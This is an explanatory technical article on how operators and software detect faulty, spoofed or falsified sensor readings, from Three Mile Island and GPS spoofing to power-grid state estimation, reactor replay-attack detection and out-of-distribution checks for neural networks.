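Even when sensors work properly, give current readings and agree with each other, an operator can draw a false conclusion if the signal measures something other than what the operator assumes. A well-known example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the rising pressure. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open while control room instruments indicated that it was closed.

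The panel light showed only that the control system had sent an electrical command to close the valve. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and states that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy. Reactor coolant escaped until operators shut another valve downstream, about two hours and 22 minutes later according to BTW Media. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), dated eight days after the accident, listed the relief valve among six failures that led to core damage and radiation releases.

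None of the tests described so far would have caught this. The signal was in range, up to date and correctly showed the command sent to the valve. A second light on the same circuit would have shown the same thing. Detecting the open valve required measuring something that depended on its real position, such as a switch on the valve itself or the temperature of the pipe behind it. Some evidence of this kind was available. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, falling coolant pressure, rising radiation in the containment building and a filling sump. The crew had to weigh these scattered signs against a light that appeared to confirm the valve was closed.

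Controllers work with a similar pair of signals. An aircraft's transponder can send both its altitude and the level the crew selected on the autopilot. CANSO's paper describes a case from April 2024 in which a crew received a ground-proximity warning on approach and climbed without clearance. The selected level was 6,000 feet, but the aircraft reached 6,500. A model that treated the selected level as the aircraft's future altitude would have been 500 feet too low.

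### What the codes in a position report promise

Aircraft A and B transmit their own positions through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). "Dependent" means the position comes from the aircraft's navigation equipment, normally a receiver for GPS or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Each aircraft also sends status codes for the quality of the position. The right-hand column gives the limits in the US rules.

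| Code | Meaning | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) | How accurate the reported position is | Under 0.05 nautical miles |
| Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) | The radius of a circle around the reported position that should contain the aircraft | Under 0.2 nautical miles |
| Source Integrity Level (SIL) | The probability that the aircraft is outside that circle | At most 1 in 10 million, per flight hour or per sample |

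If A's codes all meet the limits, A should be within 0.2 miles of its reported position, with at most one chance in 10 million that it is not. This error is small compared with the required 5 miles of separation. But the eCFR allows up to 12 seconds for a change in the NIC to appear in the broadcast, and A can fly 1.6 miles in that time while still broadcasting the old code.

Aircraft send the NIC as a number from 0 to 11. At 11 the aircraft is within 7.5 metres of the reported position, while 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. In its monitoring of interference, EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad position quality. Like any threshold, this one can miss real interference or raise false alarms. According to slides from a workshop hosted by the UN space office, UNOOSA (2021), both moderate interference and an aircraft banking in a turn can produce intermediate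 values.

### How interference defeats the codes

The codes are reliable only if the satellite signals are genuine. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin of July 3, distinguishes jamming, which stops receivers from locking onto the satellites, from spoofing, which uses counterfeit signals to make them compute a false position or time. The codes generally work as intended under jamming, because the receiver loses the signal and the NIC drops. But a spoofed receiver may calculate the wrong position from signals that are fully consistent with each other, so its codes can still indicate good data.

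PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) makes this point with several flights. Near Lima in August 2024, an aircraft on final approach broadcast positions in line with a parallel runway that was not in use. The codes do sometimes react. When an aircraft over Myanmar appeared in Australian-controlled airspace in July 2025, more than 3,000 miles away, a quality score derived from its codes fluctuated and at times fell to 0. A bad code is therefore a good reason to distrust a position, but a good code is only weak evidence that the position is correct. Aireon supplied the data and sells a monitoring service based on them, but researchers at Stanford also describe changes in the codes as only one of several signs of spoofing.

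GPS interference is now common enough that decision-support systems need to be designed to handle it. *GPS Spoofing* (2024), by the flight operations network OPSGROUP, reports that about 300 flights a day were spoofed in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. It counted 41,000 spoofed flights in the month to August 15. Official totals are lower because they count only reported events. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). CANSO notes that no clear rules require these events to be reported, so many probably go uncounted.

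The problem has continued. On November 9, 2026, suspected GPS jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and near the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). On November 25, EASA listed 43 airspace regions as the main ones affected in the previous seven days and marked six of them for spoofing.

CANSO's data from one region beside a conflict zone best show what this means for controllers. Controllers there filed 2,653 interference reports in 2024 and classed 799 as spoofing. In 513 cases they had to give aircraft headings because the crews could not navigate on their own. Fifty aircraft deviated from their clearances. The crew of one of them, at 37,000 feet, followed an automated ground-proximity warning based on bad input and climbed towards opposite-direction traffic at 38,000 feet, losing the required 1,000 feet of separation.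 No mountain on Earth is within 7,000 feet of that height, so a comparison with the ordinary barometric altimeter would have shown that the warning was false.

### How to expose a false position

A simple rate test detects some spoofing. EASA looks for pairs of positions that imply a physically impossible speed, and *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such jumps to map spoofing around the world. But the jump occurs only when the false position replaces the true one, and later false positions may follow one another smoothly. If the false position drifts gradually away from the true one, there is no jump.

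Lo and colleagues also look for speeds that are too low. In Myanmar they found airliners that appeared to fly small circles, in one case at about 70 kilometres an hour. But a low-speed limit has to allow for landings, helicopters and aircraft like the 70-knot drone. They also look for sudden changes in the difference between barometric and satellite altitude. Spoofing can alter the satellite altitude but should not affect the barometric one, so the comparison uses two instruments that fail differently.

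Radar measures an aircraft's direction and distance from a ground station, so it gives the controller a position that doesn't depend on the aircraft's receiver. In a presentation on spoofing, ICAO lists a gap between ADS-B tracks and radar tracks among the symptoms of wrong satellite signals. Software can compute that gap for every aircraft and reject the ADS-B position when the gap is too large.

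Multilateration locates an aircraft from the times at which several stations receive its ADS-B message, ignoring the position reported in it. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one station receives A's message 20 microseconds before another, A is 6 kilometres closer to the first. That places A on a curve, and another pair of stations gives a second curve that crosses the first at A's position. The false coordinates don't affect the result because the signal still comes from where the aircraft really is. Lo and colleagues used multilateration tracks to estimate the true position of a small jet on March 9, 2025, while it was reporting positions in Kaliningrad.

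Aireon does the same with receivers on satellites and flags an aircraft whose reported position is more than 3 nautical miles from the calculated one. This margin avoids false alarms but is large relative to the distances kept between aircraft. If A's reported position were 2.9 miles behind its true one, the check would not flag it. The advised 15-degree turn would then leave A and B about 3.9 miles apart instead of the expected 6.2.

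The cause of a fault can also disrupt these cross-checks, which are meant to find it. According to CANSO, most multilateration systems synchronise their stations with GPS time, and a timing error of one microsecond shifts a distance by 300 metres. In a non-mandatory bulletin, EASA recommends that air traffic providers assess how wrong satellite time would affect their systems and make sure that surveillance can withstand interference. In the United States, the congressional watchdog GAO found in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) that the FAA has more work to do against spoofing and jamming.

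## Checking readings against a model of the process

Even when an instrument has no duplicate to compare it with, software can often calculate what it should read from the readings of other instruments, because flows, pressures and voltages obey physical laws. Engineers call the difference between the actual reading and the calculated value a residual. A large residual suggests that either an instrument or the calculation is wrong.

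Suppose two pipes feed a vessel that is always full, and one pipe drains it. The meters on the inflow pipes (meters 1 and 2) read 40.2 and 60.1 litres a second. Two meters on the outflow pipe (meters 3 and 4) read 109.8 and 100.6. A vote can't settle which of meters 3 and 4 is right, because there are only two of them. But since the vessel is always full, the outflow must equal the total inflow. The inflow readings add up to 100.3, which is close to meter 4's reading and suggests that meter 3 is wrong.

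### Weighted least squares

A power grid has too many readings for anyone to do such sums by hand, so control centres use a program called a state estimator. The "state" is the smallest set of numbers from which all the other quantities can be calculated. For a grid, *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) defines it as the size of the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines meet) and the voltage's phase angle, which is its timing relative to one reference bus. The paper's test network of 27 buses therefore has 53 unknowns: 27 voltages and 26 angles. Other software then uses the estimated state to work out which lines would overload if a piece of equipment failed. A dispatcher's advisory to lower one power station's output may depend on that calculation.

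The estimator starts from a trial state, calculates what every meter should read, and adjusts the state to minimise the sum

J = Σ (reading − calculated value)² / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of each meter's errors. Dividing by σ² gives precise meters more influence. A meter with half the usual error counts four times as much.

In the example, every meter has a σ of 1 and the unknowns are the two inflows, a and b. The sum to minimise is (40.2 − a)² + (60.1 − b)² + (109.8 − a − b)² + (100.6 − a − b)². Setting its derivatives to zero gives two equations, 3a + 2b = 250.6 and 2a + 3b = 270.5. The solution is a = 42.16 and b = 62.06, for a total of 104.22.

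This is a poor estimate. Three of the four meters are consistent with a total near 100, but least squares spreads the disagreement over all four, so one bad reading has distorted both inflows and the total. An operator who saw only the fitted values could not tell that this had happened.

### Finding the bad reading

*Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes the standard two-step remedy. The chi-square test detects that something is wrong, and the largest normalised residual test then identifies the reading that is probably at fault.

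If all the meters are sound and their errors follow a normal distribution, J follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends on the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, here 4 − 2 = 2. J would then exceed 9.21 only 1% of the time. The actual J is 51.9, so at least one reading is almost certainly bad.

A bad reading pulls the fit towards itself, so its residual shows only part of its error. How much it shows depends on how well the other meters cover the same quantity. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the variances of the residuals as the diagonal of Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ, where R contains the variances of the meters' errors and H the coefficients that turn the state into readings. For the four meters, the variances of the residuals are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Since every σ is 1, these are also the shares of each meter's own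 error that remain in its residual. Dividing the residuals by the square roots of their variances puts them all on the same scale.

| Meter | Reading | Fitted value | Residual | Variance of residual | Normalised residual (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (inflow) | 40.2 | 42.16 | −1.96 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 (inflow) | 60.1 | 62.06 | −1.96 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 (outflow) | 109.8 | 104.22 | 5.58 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
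| 4 (outflow) | 100.6 | 104.22 | −3.62 | 0.6 | 4.7 |

All four meters exceed a common threshold of 3, so rejecting every meter above it would leave none. The test removes only the one that exceeds it most, meter 3, and repeats the fit. The new total is 100.5, each remaining residual is 0.1 in size, and J falls to 0.03, below the new limit of 6.63. Alternatively, the program can keep meter 3 and subtract its estimated error, which is 5.58 / 0.6 = 9.3. This gives a corrected reading of 100.5 and the same estimate as removing the meter.

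With meter 3 removed, the software can still use the other three meters and one physical law to detect the next fault. It can't identify the faulty meter, because any error now produces three normalised residuals of equal size. If another meter were lost, the software could no longer detect any faults. An operator might therefore want to know how many more faults the check could handle, as well as which meter has failed.

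As with single sensors, the thresholds trade off false alarms against missed errors. With a 1% false-alarm rate and a run every five minutes, the chi-square test would raise about three false alarms a day. Moderate errors can still go undetected. Meter 3 would have to be wrong by about 3.9 standard deviations for its normalised residual to average 3, and an inflow meter by about 4.7.

### Errors that fit the model

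Suppose technicians repair meter 3, which now reads 99.8. The fit is good, with a total of 100.22 and a J of 0.32. Then they recalibrate meters 1, 3 and 4 against a faulty reference instrument that makes each of them read 9 too high. The four readings become 49.2, 60.1, 108.8 and 109.6.

The estimated inflow in the first pipe is now 49.16 instead of 40.16, and the estimated total is 109.22. Every residual is unchanged, and so is J. The false readings are what working meters would show if the first inflow had risen by 9, so no test on these residuals can detect the fault, however strict its threshold. In the notation above, any set of errors of the form Hc, where c is a change in the state, leaves the residuals unchanged.

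This is the model-based version of common-cause failure. Chance errors in separate meters would rarely form such a pattern, but a shared cause or a person falsifying several readings together can. Teixeira and colleagues tested deliberate falsification on the kind of control-centre software that grid companies use. Even very large errors went undetected when they fitted the model. They propose adding sensors or securing some of the existing ones. For example, a second, independently calibrated meter on the first inflow pipe would still read about 40 and break the pattern.

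### When the model is wrong

The calculated value can also be the faulty one. Suppose all four meters are sound, but a drain valve modelled as shut is letting 10 litres a second out of the vessel. The meters read 40.2, 60.1, 89.8 and 90.6. J is 41.1, so the chi-square test raises an alarm. The largest normalised residuals, 6.4 each, belong to the two inflow meters. If the software removes meter 1, it discards a sound meter and hides the leak, because the other three readings agree almost perfectly, with a J of 0.32. The estimated inflow in the first pipe is then 30.1 instead of 40.

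The same ambiguity exists in software for real grids. *pandapower* (2017) describes an open-source program for analysing them and notes that the chi-square test also reacts when the network's assumed layout does not fit the measurements. It adds that bad data can stop the estimator from reaching a solution. The operator then has no estimate, and may have no residuals to help find the cause.

### The blackout of August 2003

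On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. US and Canadian investigators found that the state estimator at MISO, the organisation that oversaw the reliability of a large part of the Midwestern grid, had been out of action for most of the afternoon. The cause was incorrect information in the estimator about which lines were in service, not a faulty meter.

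MISO normally ran the estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15 it produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch because the model still showed an out-of-service line as in service. MISO had not yet set up an automatic link for that line's status. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. But the analyst had switched off the automatic five-minute runs to work on the problem, and went to lunch without switching them back on.

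Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the automatic runs, but the estimator again failed to find a solution. At 14:02 another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and shut off. It was in a neighbouring organisation's area and had no automatic link to the estimator either. An engineer suspected this line by 15:09, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The engineer kept trying for about 20 minutes to solve the model with the line included, until a phone call to the neighbour confirmed that it was out. The estimator and the programs that depended on it returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before failures began to cascade across the region.

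In the meantime, MISO could not see how little margin remained in northern Ohio. A large generating unit near Cleveland had shut down at 13:31, and without it the loss of another major line would overload others. MISO could not run the analysis that would have revealed this because it had no estimate of the current state, so it issued no warning. At 15:05 the utility FirstEnergy lost such a line. MISO received the signals from the line's circuit breakers, but its software did not connect them to the line, and staff discovered the loss only that evening.

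FirstEnergy's own operators were in a worse position. Their alarm software had stopped shortly after 14:14, and they didn't know it. Some of the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last value received as a flat line, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. When a neighbouring company rang about a line that had briefly tripped, an operator dismissed the report, which didn't match what FirstEnergy's own tools showed. By about 15:46, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been the only way to prevent the blackout.

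The investigators gave more weight to FirstEnergy's computer failures and to untrimmed trees than to MISO's estimator. Still, the episode shows the limits of a residual as a warning. The mismatch at 12:15 correctly signaled an error but did not identify the line whose status was wrong. People with other sources of information had to do that, and during the second failure one of them confidently gave a wrong answer.

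### Predicting the next reading

Ordinary least squares is a form of static estimation, which keeps no record of earlier states, according to *Power System Anomaly Detection* (2022, title shortened). A Kalman filter uses its last estimate and a model of how the process changes to predict the next reading, then compares the prediction with the reading that arrives. The difference, called the innovation, serves as a residual over time.

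Aircraft A flies 1.6 nautical miles during each 12-second turn of a radar. If the last estimate put it 40 miles from the crossing point, the filter predicts 38.4. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 miles and the radar reading one of 0.05, the innovation should have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.05²), or about 0.11 miles. If the track has frozen, the next reading is still 40.0 and the innovation is 1.6 miles, about 14 times its standard deviation, so the filter exposes the fault at the first report. With several signals, software can combine the squared innovations and apply a chi-square test, as before.

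If the reading passes the test, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. This share, called the gain, is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.8 here. A bad reading that passes therefore affects the next prediction too. If a fault makes the error grow by 0.05 miles with each report, and the filter takes A's speed as known, the drift produces an innovation that settles at about 0.06 miles, roughly half the normal spread. After 40 reports, or eight minutes, the estimated position is 2 miles wrong and the innovations still look normal.

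Old readings can cause similar trouble if they come from steady operation. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 proof by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli about such readings in linear systems. When the old readings replace live ones, the chi-square detector eventually raises alarms no more often than it would if nothing had been falsified. Adding a small known disturbance to the process makes old readings easier to recognise but reduces the quality of control somewhat.

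### Learned models in nuclear plants

The methods described so far need equations for the process. Many signals in a nuclear plant rise and fall together in ways that are hard to write down exactly, so engineers can learn the relations from past data instead. The motive is partly to save money. Plants traditionally calibrate instruments by hand during refueling shutdowns, but NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, written by University of Tennessee researchers in 2007, cites studies in which less than 5% of the instruments needed any correction. Monitoring during operation could show which instruments need it.

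The review examines auto-associative kernel regression, in which a program stores past snapshots of all the signals, taken when the sensors were working correctly. When a new snapshot arrives, the program calculates its distance from every stored one, usually as the square root of the summed squared differences. It converts each distance d into a weight with a bell-shaped function, exp(−d²/2h²), so that closer matches count more. The bandwidth, h, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The program then estimates each sensor's reading as the weighted average of that sensor's stored values.

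For example, three sensors measure the level in the same tank, and the model has three stored snapshots, in which the sensors all read 50, all read 52 or all read 54. The true level is 52, but one sensor has drifted and reads 55, so the new snapshot is 52, 52, 55. Its distance is 3 from the stored 52s, 3 from the stored 54s and 5.7 from the stored 50s. With a bandwidth of 1, the 52s and 54s get equal weight and the 50s almost none, so the estimate for every sensor is 53. The residuals are −1, −1 and 2, so the two accurate sensors appear to be off by 1 and the drifted sensor's error of 3 appears to be 2.

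The review measures both effects as shares of a sensor's error. Auto-sensitivity is the share that appears in the sensor's own estimate, and cross-sensitivity, or spillover, is the share that appears in the other sensors' estimates. Both are a third in this example. In a model of three real water-level sensors in a reactor's pressurizer, the tank that regulates coolant pressure, auto-sensitivity ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 and cross-sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.36. At an auto-sensitivity of 0.71, only 29% of a drift shows up as a residual, so the alarm limit has to allow for the hidden part. This model's estimates were still precise enough to detect drifts of 0.33% to 0.58% of the sensors' range.

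Using more signals reduces the spillover. In a model with nine flow and pressure sensors, cross-sensitivity was between 0.05 and 0.15. But the smallest detectable drift varied from 0.09% of the range for one steam-pressure sensor to 3.6% for a noisy steam-flow sensor. The usual goal is about 1%. An operator who sees "no drift detected" would need to know which kind of sensor the message is about.

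Errors in the training data can also carry over into a learned model. The researchers added 30 false values to 30,000 training snapshots for the pressurizer, or 0.1%. For one sensor, an uncertainty range that should have contained 95% of the later residuals then contained only 26%. These outliers were easy to find because the correlations between the sensors fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.47 and 0.64. A sensor stuck at its average value for half the training period was harder to spot because its correlations with the others stayed at 0.96 or higher, although a check for unchanging values would have caught it. The review recommends inspecting the training data by eye, whatever the automatic checks find.

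Kernel regression also works best when the plant runs steadily. The researchers trained both models only on data from high-power operation. *On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* notes that engineers have validated such monitoring for steady full-time output but have documented little of its use in plants that raise and lower output to follow demand.

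### Falsified signals at a research reactor

Two 2025 studies from Purdue University used neural networks to detect false readings while a reactor's power was changing. Both used data from PUR-1, the university's small research reactor, which has fully digital instruments and is licensed for 10 kilowatts. The researchers trained the networks only on genuine data, so they did not need real examples of falsified reactor signals, which are too rare to learn from.

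Dahm and colleagues collected 265,000 seconds (about 74 hours) of reactor operating data. Their network uses eight signals, including the neutron count (a measure of reactor power) and the positions and movements of the control rods, to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead. The residual is the difference between the predicted and received counts. For the tests, they replaced one, two or five signals with recordings from past shutdowns, so that the data falsely showed the reactor shutting down.

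An alarm limit on each second's residual correctly classified 66% to 77% of the seconds in the falsified data. The researchers then averaged the residual over the past 5 seconds, to catch sudden faults, and over the past 60, to catch subtler ones. Accuracy rose to 93%, with false positives on under 1% of the genuine data, which included real emergency shutdowns. The method detected about 81% of the falsified seconds (its recall). Most errors came at the start, when the false readings still resembled the true ones. False data that stay very close to the real values remain undetectable, but the researchers argue that these do no harm until the gap grows.

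The researchers used attribution to show where an alarm came from. Attribution scores each input's contribution to an output, in this case the prediction error. They compared each signal with a steady continuation of its current level, because the long-term average used by the usual methods makes little sense for a reactor whose power keeps changing. Falsified signals that agreed with the false neutron count reduced the error and got negative scores, while genuine signals scored near zero.

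They also wrote simple rules based on the physics of the reactor, which give results that are easier for an operator to interpret. One rule compares the neutron count with its separately reported rate of change. Every flagged point broke this rule when only the count was false, but none did when the count and the rate were both false and matched each other, for the same reason that errors of 9, 0, 9 and 9 leave no residual. In that case, a rule that looks for changes in the rate while no rod is moving caught about a quarter of the flagged points. With five false signals, a rule comparing the rods' positions with their movements caught 94%. A message such as "rod position changed, but rod not moving" also shows the operator which instruments to check.

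In the second study, *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) remove the dependence on a single predicted signal by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild them. Because the autoencoder has learned only genuine patterns, it rebuilds false combinations badly, and the rebuilding error serves as the residual. They trained it on 47 operating cycles of about an hour and a half each and adjusted it on 24 emergency shutdowns. In the tests, one to six of the nine signals repeated earlier steady readings while the reactor was shutting down.

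The method correctly classified 96% to 98% of the seconds in the falsified data and 97% in the normal data, with the alarm limit at 0.15 on a scale where each signal runs from 0 to 1. Vasili and colleagues then compared each signal with its expected behaviour during a shutdown. Signals that departed from this behaviour received high positive scores, and the software marked them in red. The software located 95% to 99% of each falsified stretch, but it needed about 10 seconds to recognise the pattern and kept marking signals for about 10 seconds after the falsification ended.

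A falsified signal has a positive score in this study but a negative one in the earlier study because the comparisons differ. An operator could easily misinterpret the raw numbers, so it is better to mark the signal in red or name it. Genuine signals could still be marked as false if the comparison is wrong, for example if the software compares readings with those expected in a shutdown while the reactor is doing something else.

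Both sets of figures come from one small reactor and a few kinds of falsification, and the signals for rod movement stayed genuine in every test. Without any genuine signal that conflicted with the false ones, there might have been no residual to explain. False alarms could also be a burden in daily use. If the error rates on normal data held during continuous operation, the first method would wrongly flag about 29 seconds of every hour and the second about 108 seconds. Neither study tested whether operators would still act on a real alarm after a few shifts of false ones.

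## Checking whether the input resembles the training data

A network can produce a wrong output from readings that pass every accuracy check if its training data contained nothing like them, as with the 70-knot drone. Training fits the output to the examples supplied and doesn't constrain it for other inputs.

A model can make large errors on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose one learns from airliners weighing 50 to 80 tonnes that the climb rate in feet per minute is about 3,100 minus 20 for each tonne. It would predict 1,500 for an 80-tonne aircraft, but nearly 3,100 for a 0.1-tonne solar-powered drone that might manage only 200. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), any performance guarantee requires the input to fit the distribution identified during development.

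### Writing down the design domain

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an operational design domain (ODD) by listing its parameters, their permitted values and, where relevant, how often those values occur.

At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, developed a table format for such domains. They tried it on a research collision-avoidance system whose neural networks replace a table of precomputed advice too large for most aircraft computers. The domain of the network for climb and descent advice has 16 parameters, including these five:

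| Parameter | Permitted values | Distribution | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 feet a minute | Not given | ADS-B |
| Difference in altitude | −10,000 to 10,000 feet | Not given | Not given |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 seconds | Not given | Not given |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds | Constant | Not given |
| GPS inaccuracy | None | Constant | GPS |

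The last two rows are unrealistic. No pilot reacts instantly, so actual use would fall outside this domain from the first advisory. Any spoofed aircraft would also fall outside it, but a monitor could detect this only through the accuracy checks described earlier.

The distribution column is filled in only for constants because the developers have yet to collect the data that the other distributions depend on. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format also cannot make the permitted range of one parameter depend on another. It therefore allows every combination of permitted values, including strange ones. Excluding those requires either rules that link the parameters or a joint distribution, which gives the frequency of each combination.

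Some of the rules come from physics. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) consider two aircraft whose vertical gap can close by at most 3,200 feet a minute. For them to come within 100 feet of each other, the gap must be below about 633 feet ten seconds before their closest approach. Other links, such as the one between altitude and speed in ordinary traffic, have no exact formula, so engineers must estimate them from records.

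A large dataset may still leave most of a domain empty. Stefani and colleagues divided the altitude difference into steps of 30 feet, the aircraft's own vertical rate into steps of 200 feet a minute and the time into steps of one second. After they removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict, 76,416 combinations remained. Their 1.97 million rows of data, which came from experiments with other aims, covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. A combination counts as covered if it has a single record, so even full coverage wouldn't prove that the advice is right.

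A domain can also lack a parameter that matters. Werner and colleagues point to an earlier domain for horizontal collision avoidance whose six parameters omitted aircraft type, so a helicopter would have counted as familiar. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty data" for such cases, which fall inside the domain as written but would fall outside it if the developer had described it properly.

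### Two ordinary values, one unusual pair

Suppose the aircraft in the training data have a mean altitude of 20,000 feet with a standard deviation of 10,000, and a mean speed of 350 knots with a standard deviation of 100. Higher aircraft generally fly faster, and the correlation between altitude and speed is 0.9. A surveillance drone is flying at 35,000 feet and 200 knots, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean altitude and 1.5 below the mean speed, so its standardised values are (1.5, −1.5). Each value passes a range check, because airliners cruise at 35,000 feet and fly at 200 knots shortly after take-off.

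The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean while allowing for correlation. For two standardised inputs x and y with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the drone, this is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45. For an airliner at 35,000 feet and 500 knots, which is (1.5, 1.5), it is (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 2.4. If the training data follow a normal distribution, 99% of pairs drawn from it score below 9.21, so the test rejects the drone and accepts the airliner.

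If a fault then makes the drone's speed read 500 knots, the pair becomes (1.5, 1.5) and passes. Kaakai and colleagues describe a similar error in a model for take-off. A data error changes an altitude of 20,000 feet, well outside the model's domain, to 2,000 feet, which looks normal. They call such a value an inlier. Checking whether an input resembles the training data therefore can't replace checking whether it is accurate.

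### Domains with holes and bends

The Mahalanobis limit draws an ellipse around the training data, but real data may form a curved band or surround an empty region. The method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) follows the shape of the data more closely. The software scores the new input against each stored record, and as in kernel regression, the score falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. To combine the scores, the software subtracts each one from 1, multiplies the results and subtracts the product from 1. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the combined score reaches a threshold, the input counts as inside the domain.

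To test this, they took the collision-avoidance data and excluded a dangerous region in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the remaining data, wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from the region that were marked as excluded.

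Another test used a mix of random points and slightly altered records. The method rejected about 41% of the points within the vertical system's known domain and 54% of those within the horizontal system's. The rejected points lay in parts of the domain that the recorded data did not cover. Rejecting them is arguably right, since a network's behaviour there is uncertain, but each rejection would leave the pilot without an advisory.

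### Internal features and disagreement

Comparing the raw pixels of camera images is of little use, because two pictures of the same runway can differ in nearly every pixel. Engineers can instead compare the network's internal features, the numbers that one of its later layers produces. They run the training images through the network, keep the features from the images it handled correctly, and summarise them, such as by the lowest and highest value of each feature. During operation, the software rejects an image whose features do not fit this summary.

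Comparing features can miss an unfamiliar input if the network has discarded the information that distinguishes it from the training data. Stefani and colleagues note that inputs with different meanings can have nearly the same features. For example, if a network has learned to discard speed, a slow drone and an airliner may have identical features in its later layers.

Another method is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. For the 80-tonne airliner, five networks might predict climb rates of 1,480, 1,490, 1,500, 1,510 and 1,520 feet a minute, with a standard deviation of 16. For the solar drone, they might predict 900, 1,700, 2,300, 3,000 and 4,100, with a standard deviation of about 1,225. The spread is larger for the drone because the training data constrained the networks' predictions for airliners but not for drones.

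Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, just as three iced probes can all give the same wrong reading. Running the networks together also takes five times as much computing as running one. After tests on robots, *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) recommends using a model's uncertainty only to support another criterion.

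### Confidence and calibration

Many networks turn their scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the possible answers, and the highest percentage often serves as the confidence. If a network can choose only between a left turn and a right turn, the two percentages will add up to 100 even when neither turn is safe. High confidence therefore means that the network scored one answer far above the others, and that answer can still be wrong.

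Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Suppose a system gives 1,000 advisories, each with 90% confidence. If 900 are right, it is well calibrated at that level, but if only 700 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Calibration describes a group and can hide large differences within it. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 advisories concern airliners and 784 of those are right, while 200 concern drones and 116 of those are right. In total, 900 are right, so the system is perfectly calibrated at 90%. But its success rate is 98% for airliners and 58% for drones, and the controller sees "90%" for both. If drones later become more common, the overall success rate will fall below 90% even if the network stays the same.

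### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single confidence figure with a range that has a guaranteed success rate, under one important assumption. The procedure is short:

1. Set aside cases that the model did not train on, for example 99 flights with known climb rates.
2. Run the model on them and sort its errors by size.
3. Choose the success rate. For 90%, take the 90th smallest error, here 300 feet a minute.
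4. Add and subtract that error from each new prediction. A prediction of 1,500 becomes a range of 1,200 to 1,800.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new flight is of the same kind as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors. This holds even if the errors don't follow a normal distribution or the model is poor, though a poor model produces wide ranges.

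The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would make no statistical difference. A sensor fault breaks this assumption. Suppose the weight of an 80-tonne airliner is recorded as 60 tonnes. The simple model then predicts a climb of 1,900 feet a minute, with a range of 1,600 to 2,200, while the aircraft climbs at about 1,500. The range is as narrow as before, so nothing on the screen would reveal the error. Drift also breaks the assumption, for example if airlines adopt slower climbs to save fuel. Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average, so a 90% range could be wrong for every drone if drones were fewer than one flight in ten.

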